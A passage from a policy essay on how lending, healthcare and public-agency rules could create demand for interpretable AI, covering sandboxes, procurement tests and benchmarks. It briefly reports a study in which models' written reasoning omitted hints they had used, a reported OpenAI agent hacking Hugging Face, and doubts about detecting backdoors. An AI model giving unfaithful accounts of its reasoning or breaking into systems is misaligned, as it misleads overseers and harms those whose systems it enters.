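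The number of systems is also a poor measure of how many people an opaque model affects. In a survey of this kind, nuFormer would count as one system, the same as an internal chatbot that answers staff questions. The share of credit decisions made by each type of model would be a better measure, but none of these surveys reports it.

### Language models in clinics and agencies

Doctors have adopted language models quickly, mainly for paperwork. In surveys by the American Medical Association, the share of US doctors who used AI at work rose from 38 per cent in 2023 to 66 per cent in 2024, and documentation was among the most common uses. An AI scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the notes. The doctor doesn't need to know why the model chose a sentence, because she was in the room and can correct it. Software that only writes up a visit generally falls outside the FDA's device rules,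 so its maker doesn't need the exemption for advice that doctors can check.

Language models have also begun to advise on treatment. Robert Korom and colleagues (2025) studied a tool based on OpenAI's GPT-4o over nearly 40,000 patient visits at 15 clinics in Nairobi. The tool read clinicians' notes during visits and warned them of possible mistakes. Doctors who later reviewed a sample of the records found that clinicians with the tool made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors than those without it. Patients did not report clearly better recoveries. OpenAI took part in the study and has an interest in its result, but the study is the kind of evidence that London wants regulators to put first.

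A language model, unlike a heat map, can give reasons for its warnings in ordinary English. A clinician can check those reasons against the patient's condition, so they are useful even if the model reached its conclusion in some other way. But they are much weaker evidence of how the model works. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this by adding hints about the answer to questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only 25 per cent of the time. For DeepSeek's R1, the figure was 39 per cent. Newer models' written reasoning may be more faithful, but a hospital or regulator that accepts written reasons at face value can satisfy its demand for explanation without buying an interpretable model.

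Public agencies have also adopted foundation models. The US Government Accountability Office found that generative AI projects at 11 federal agencies rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024. Britain gave 20,000 civil servants an AI assistant for drafting and summarising in late 2024, and has tested a tool that sorts thousands of replies to public consultations by theme. In August 2025 OpenAI offered ChatGPT to American federal agencies for $1 per agency for a year, a price that no specialist supplier of interpretable models could match for long.

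An official who drafts a letter with a language model is still responsible for the decision in it. The duty to give reasons applies to that decision, but earlier steps can determine the outcome. If a model summarises a 200-page disability file and leaves out a hospital stay, the official may refuse the claim and give lawful, sincere reasons based on an incomplete summary. The claimant would see the reasons but probably not the summary. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions has used AI to read claimants' letters and identify vulnerable people who need help first. People whose letters the system ranks low receive no decision, so they have nothing to appeal.

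### Where interpretable models are holding on

Many lenders still use simple models. Baesens and colleagues write that linear models, which include scorecards, have the strongest claim to being the industry standard in credit risk. They describe boosted trees with a separate explanation method as the nearest rival. Staff at Wells Fargo, one of the largest American banks, released PiML, free software for building and testing interpretable models, including additive ones. This is good evidence that the bank's model validators want such models, but not that the bank uses them to decide on loans.

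The opaque models have mostly entered through tasks that the rules leave alone:

| Task | Are reasons owed to the person affected? | What is in use or arriving |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing a loan application | Yes | Scorecards, boosted trees with explanations, a few transformers |
| Offering a higher credit limit unasked | Not in the United States | Transformers such as nuFormer |
| Estimating losses after default | No | Tabular foundation models, so far in tests |
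| Writing up a consultation | No | Language models |
| Sorting letters to an agency | Usually not | Language models |
| Refusing a benefit | Yes | Officials and simple rules, sometimes with AI summaries |

The protected market therefore seems to be splitting by task more than shrinking. Scorecards and rules remain common where someone must justify a refusal, while opaque models are spreading to the tasks around them. But the protected share of these sectors' AI use is almost certainly falling. The boundary is also weak in lending, because Nubank put its model into production without reporting any new method for explaining it. If a few large American or European lenders used transaction transformers for ordinary loan refusals, that would be strong evidence that the protected market itself was shrinking.

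Interpretable models are also arriving from outside these sectors, but on a much smaller scale. GAMformer and the weighted-average models are research projects, while nuFormer is in daily use.

The entry of transformers helps the hopeful claim in one way. A bank that runs nuFormer, unlike a lender with a scorecard, needs to know what the numbers inside a transformer represent, which is the frontier laboratories' problem on a smaller scale. It could try sparse autoencoders on its embeddings, or train a transformer around named concepts as Guide Labs does, and the results would interest people who study language models. The papers on nuFormer and PRAGMA report no such work, and a bank has little reason to pay for it while rerunning the model with three transactions deleted is enough to fill in the letter.

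## Policies that could connect these sectors to frontier development

Lenders don't yet need to know what happens inside their models. Governments could create that need through law or purchasing. They could also help people who work on loan decisions and people who build frontier models learn from each other. Five policies look plausible, and all of them would work better if there were a way to test whether an explanation is true.

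In one such test, a tester changes a copy of the model so that it gives a lower score to, say, anyone who moved house twice in a year, then checks whether its explanations mention the moves. If they do, they are faithful, meaning that they give the reasons that produced the result. Anthropic's researchers tested Claude's written reasoning similarly, by adding hints to questions. The method suits scorecards as well as language models, so lenders and frontier developers could compare results.

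### Extending the duty to give reasons

Generative models are mostly used for steps that come before a regulated decision, such as summarising a disability file, and nobody has to give reasons for those steps. A wider duty to explain would cover any generative model whose output materially affects a regulated decision, even if a person signs the decision. In the disability example, the agency would have to keep the summary, show it to the claimant on request, and hold evidence that the model's explanations had passed a test. The developer would have to give testers enough access to the model to run that test.

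This would repair the transfer link, because the work on explanations would be done on the frontier model itself and nobody would have to adapt lessons from a scorecard. The SCHUFA ruling is a precedent because it placed the duty on the firm that builds the score, and a bank that rents a language model over the internet depends on its supplier as a lender depends on that firm.

The developer could respond by leaving the market. If regulated decisions bring in 1 per cent of its revenue, banning that use in its terms of service may cost less than redesigning a model that sells well everywhere else. A language model can also write a plausible reason for any decision, so unless someone tests the explanations, the duty to explain decisions could produce only text that doesn't show how they were made.

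### Buying explanations that have passed a test

An agency could put the same test into a tender. Suppose it wants a $1 million system for prioritising benefit claims. Its tester plants ten causes in each bidder's system, one at a time, and reads 50 explanations for each cause. The agency bases a tenth of the bid's marks on the share of explanations that name the planted cause, and holds back $100,000 of the price until the finished system matches its bid score. Suppliers would then earn money for true explanations, which would strengthen the demand and revenue links.

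American accessibility rules are an encouraging precedent. Since 2001 federal agencies have generally had to buy technology that disabled people can use, and large software companies build accessibility features into products they sell to everyone. But suppliers usually report on the accessibility of their own products, and a tender for interpretable AI would need an outside tester instead.

Many buyers don't know what to ask for. The Norwegian Data Protection Authority's *Simplifai and NVE, exit report* concerns a machine-learning tool that archives correspondence for public bodies. The report calls for practical examples of requirements that agencies can set when they buy such technology. Contracts could also take effect sooner than legislation, because the AI Act's deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities is 2 August 2030, according to Cooley.

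Price is the likeliest cause of failure. An agency that can have a general-purpose chatbot for $1 a year may never hold a tender.

### Exemptions that a product has to earn

A regulator could reduce the paperwork for systems whose explanations pass a test. In the earlier example, a bank would pay at most $40,000 extra for an interpretable scoring system priced at $500,000, or 8 per cent of the price. If passing the test also saved the bank $60,000 in documentation, it would pay up to $100,000 extra, or 20 per cent. The policy would therefore strengthen developers' financial incentive to make their systems interpretable.

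The FDA's exemption for software whose advice doctors can check shows that the idea is workable, but software makers can decide for themselves that their products qualify. A stricter version would require an outside test and a public listing.

Such an exemption could easily reward the wrong products. If only additive models can qualify, the money will go to scorecards that were already readable, so language models should be able to qualify too. Amsterdam's Smart Check was readable and still flagged the wrong people, so the exemption should cover only paperwork, and qualifying products should still have their results tested.

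### Sandboxes that publish their findings

A regulatory sandbox lets a company try out a new product for a limited time under a regulator's supervision. The idea began in British financial regulation in 2016. *AI regulatory sandboxes*, a European Parliament briefing (Marcelin, 2026), cites an August 2025 count in which Spain was the only one of the EU's 27 member states with an AI sandbox in operation. Spain's sandbox took in 12 high-risk systems, and the Spanish authority drew on the experience for guidelines it published in December 2025. Every member state must have access to a sandbox by 2 August 2027, a year later than first planned.

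People outside the company can learn from a sandbox only if they can read its findings. Norway has the best record of publishing them. The Norwegian Data Protection Authority gives free guidance in exchange for full openness about its assessments. *From watchdogs to partners in tech innovation* (Paul and Åm, 2025) counts 16 projects by the end of 2024, most of them in public services, each with a published report. Sweden's authority, IMY, also published its reasoning at the end of a pilot with two health-care providers.

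Two Norwegian projects are directly relevant to interpretable AI. In one, the welfare agency NAV wanted to predict which people on sick leave would need follow-up. The Norwegian Data Protection Authority's report *NAV* concludes that advisers need to understand how the model works in order to judge its predictions independently. In the other, a university gave 15 people full access to Microsoft's Copilot, an assistant built on large language models, and then decided against deploying it fully. A small public programme thus examined a product based on frontier technology and published its findings.

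EU law is weaker on this point. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that authorities must publish their annual reports or abstracts of them, but may publish a project's report only if the company agrees. A scoring firm that guards its method as a trade secret will presumably refuse. The Act also spares participants from fines if they follow the authority's guidance in good faith, and lawmakers could make publication a condition of that protection.

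The amended Act lets the EU's AI Office open a sandbox for systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models, which would bring frontier developers in directly. But Cooley notes that national authorities still lead in supervising financial institutions, so a bank's credit model would normally go to a national sandbox. Lessons would pass between the two sandboxes only if both published their findings.

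*Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) groups the likely problems with sandboxes under capacity, coordination and attractiveness to companies. Capacity was short in Norway, where the authority had 68 staff and more than 4,200 new cases in 2023. Officials there told Paul and Åm that sandbox work took time from enforcement and that they had little chance to follow up finished projects. On coordination, Marcelin warns that companies may choose the most lenient country.

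Efforts to attract companies could do more harm. The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026) reports that on 4 December member states agreed on principles for all kinds of sandboxes, which may include temporary exemptions from specific rules. Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, sees the proposal behind them as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up. A sandbox that attracted lenders by suspending their duty to explain decisions would weaken the demand that interpretable AI depends on.

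### A benchmark that several sectors share

Orgad and colleagues observe that most of machine learning gets immediate feedback from benchmarks, while interpretability has no agreed measure of success. A public body could provide one. It would maintain a set of lending, medical and benefits models whose behavior has a deliberately planted cause. Each year it would rank explanation methods by how often they find that cause, how much they cost and how much they reduce accuracy. Frontier developers could enter their language models too, and the body would write up failures that recur across sectors. The benchmark would help researchers improve explanation methods and apply what they learn in these sectors to frontier models.

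The American standards agency NIST has long tested face recognition programs and published the results under developers' names. The best programs failed to find the right face in 4 per cent of its searches in 2014 and 0.2 per cent in 2018. Neural networks account for most of the improvement, but buyers could see from the tests which suppliers had improved.

Singapore offers a closer precedent. In a pilot, the government digital agency's AI Verify Foundation (2025) matched 16 testing firms with 17 organisations that used generative AI in about ten industries, including banking and health care. OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026) records that the pilot became a continuing programme in July 2025.

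Participants in the pilot rarely used ready-made benchmarks, because the errors they feared depended on their own documents and customers. A shared benchmark should therefore standardise the testing method and let each sector supply its own cases. The foundation also chose not to see the test results, which probably made companies more willing to join. As a result, it could collect advice about testing but could not record which products failed. Very few participants prioritised the risk of telling users too little, so a body that let its members choose the tests might never test explanations.

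Industry programmes raise the same concern. MLCommons (2026), an industry association, has announced a scheme for assessing the reliability of AI in finance, health care and manufacturing. Its backers include Google and Microsoft, which have the money and reach to make a benchmark widely used, but also an interest in tests that opaque models pass.

### Which instruments need a political majority

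The five instruments divide as follows between fit-and-conform, which leaves the market's standards alone, and stretch-and-transform, which changes them:

| Instrument | Link it mainly repairs | Strategy | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wider duty to give reasons | Transfer | Stretch-and-transform | Frontier developers and their regulated customers |
| Purchasing with tested explanations | Demand and money | Fit-and-conform for one agency, stretch-and-transform if every agency must do it | Suppliers that fail the test, and taxpayers |
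| Earned exemptions | Money | Fit-and-conform | Regulators, who receive less paperwork |
| Published sandboxes | Learning | Fit-and-conform | Taxpayers, and companies that give up some secrecy |
| Shared benchmark | Learning and transfer | Fit-and-conform | Taxpayers or industry members |

A fit-and-conform instrument needs a budget and companies willing to take part. Norway's sandbox had a budget of 9.2 million kroner in 2022, a little under $1 million, and participation was voluntary.

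Stretch-and-transform imposes costs on a few companies that know what they stand to lose and can afford to lobby. The benefits go to people who mostly don't know that a model will one day assess them wrongly. Supporters therefore need a majority to pass the rule and continued support to keep it, because a later government can postpone it, as the EU did with its credit-scoring duties. The rule also needs staff to enforce it. The EU gained the power to demand access to frontier models on 2 August 2026, but its evaluation unit had 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

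### Dilemmas of protection

Schot and Geels describe niche policy as a series of dilemmas in which opposite pieces of advice are both sound. New technologies need protection, but too much of it produces "white elephants" that never face real competition. For interpretable AI, governments can ease this dilemma by making the applicant's right to reasons permanent and setting end dates for the purchasing preferences and exemptions that give suppliers a commercial advantage.

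Trying a variety of interpretability methods helps people learn, but it also spreads money thinly and makes buyers wait to see which design wins. Mandating one method would still be a mistake, because nobody yet knows whether frontier developers will get further with built-in concepts, sparse autoencoders or something else. A government would do better to standardize the test. It could fund many small attempts, judge them all by whether they find the same planted causes, and pay for larger models only where a method does well.

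Incumbents have money, computers and influence, but Schot and Geels warn that they may hinder or contain a radical innovation. Outsiders have new ideas but few resources, and in this field they can't work alone because the frontier companies control access to their models. Those companies could reasonably provide the models while universities, auditors and consumer groups design the tests.

Advocates also face a dilemma over timing, since they can either wait until the regime is in trouble or try to cause the trouble. Stan reports that an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, days before the EU's new powers began. Incidents like this can quickly create a majority for strict rules, but legislators will then need a test that already works.

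### Four objections

Critics expect explanation rules to become a ritual in which lenders buy software to write longer explanation letters and regulators count them, without anyone understanding the models better. Schot and Geels saw something similar in their own field, where many exercises in imagining a sustainable future had become a way to display good intentions. The best answer to this criticism is a test that banks can fail. An examiner could plant known causes in a copy of a bank's model and fail the bank if, say, a third of the explanations miss them. The examiner would have to keep inventing new causes, because suppliers will learn to recognise the ones used most often.

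False assurance is a more serious danger. If a tester checks 300 explanations and finds none false, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. A lender might accept that rate, but a frontier model answers an enormous number of requests, and the failure that matters might occur once in a million. Showing that the rate is lower than that would take about 3 million tests without a failure, and the result would apply only to the kinds of request tested. Officials may also read too much into a good result. CADE's *The European Commission launches consultation on draft rules for AI regulatory sandboxes* says that a sandbox report does not certify compliance with the AI Act, but under the Act authorities must take such reports "positively into account".

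Passing an interpretability test should count only for the use and the model version that the tester examined. The certificate should name both and expire when either changes. For a frontier model's general safety, evidence of a hidden cause should be a reason to stop, but finding none should not count in the model's favor, so exemptions earned by passing should never extend to frontier safety rules. Giving up on interpretability would not remove the danger of misplaced trust, because companies would still need some grounds for trusting their models. Orgad and colleagues doubt that outside testing alone can rule out hidden backdoors.

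Some people worry that understanding models better will make their capabilities grow faster. Orgad and colleagues present this as a benefit, since knowing why a design works would save developers labour and computing power. They cite a study of robot learning that identified harmful training examples and achieved state-of-the-art results with only 33 per cent of the original data. One reply is that frontier companies already have strong commercial reasons to look for such savings, and a few million dollars from lenders and hospitals would add little. Governments could also spend money on testing explanations instead of on new training methods. This answers only part of the objection, which becomes stronger as the policies succeed, because a method good enough to change how companies build frontier models could well make those models more capable too.

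The last objection is that this is an expensive way to fund shared research. If suppliers reinvest between 1 and 10 per cent of what customers pay for interpretability in methods that others can use, each dollar of shared research costs those customers between $10 and $100. A grant agency that spends a fifth of its budget on administration can deliver the same dollar for $1.25. On these figures, the market route costs between 8 and 80 times as much as direct funding, which can also pay for work on language models directly. DARPA ran a direct funding programme for explainable AI from 2017 to 2021.

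Sector rules are clearly a worse way to pay for research than direct funding. A government that wants interpretable frontier models should fund the research directly, and use sandboxes and a shared benchmark to test the results. Regulated customers still get explanations for their money, and many would have to provide those explanations anyway. They can also give researchers real decisions to study and a reason to find out when a method fails, which grants often don't.

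### How protection would end

In a controlled phase-out, applicants would keep their right to reasons while suppliers gradually lost their advantages. Suppose public agencies treat a bid for an interpretable system as 10 per cent cheaper than it is. The body that runs the benchmark could publish these measures every year:

| Measure | Threshold for reducing protection |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | The best interpretable system's AUC is within 0.01 of the best opaque system's |
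| Faithfulness | Its explanations name the planted cause in at least 95 per cent of 1,000 cases |
| Unprotected sales | At least 25 per cent of suppliers' new sales go to customers with no duty, preference or exemption |

If the technology met all three thresholds two years running, the government would cut the preference from 10 per cent to 5 per cent. It would remove the rest a year later if sales outside the protected sectors had not fallen. The exact figures are debatable, but these sales are the most informative measure, because customers who don't have to explain their decisions to anyone have no reason to buy interpretable AI for show.

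Protection also needs an end date in case the technology fails. Hoogma and colleagues found that a niche takes five years or more to build momentum, so eight years would be a fair trial. If unprotected sales were still below 5 per cent by then, the preference would end. If no frontier developer had used a method from the programme in a model on general sale, the government could no longer justify the spending by its effect on frontier AI.

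The American tax credit for electric cars had a measurable trigger of this sort. Once a manufacturer had sold 200,000 qualifying cars in the United States, its customers' credit fell in steps to zero over about a year. The rule counted sales that the credit had encouraged, so reaching the limit did not show whether the cars would sell without help. It also penalised the companies that had moved first, Tesla and General Motors, whose customers lost the credit while their rivals' customers kept it. Congress abolished the limit in 2022 and the whole credit in 2025. A written test helps suppliers plan, but a later legislature can still change or repeal it.
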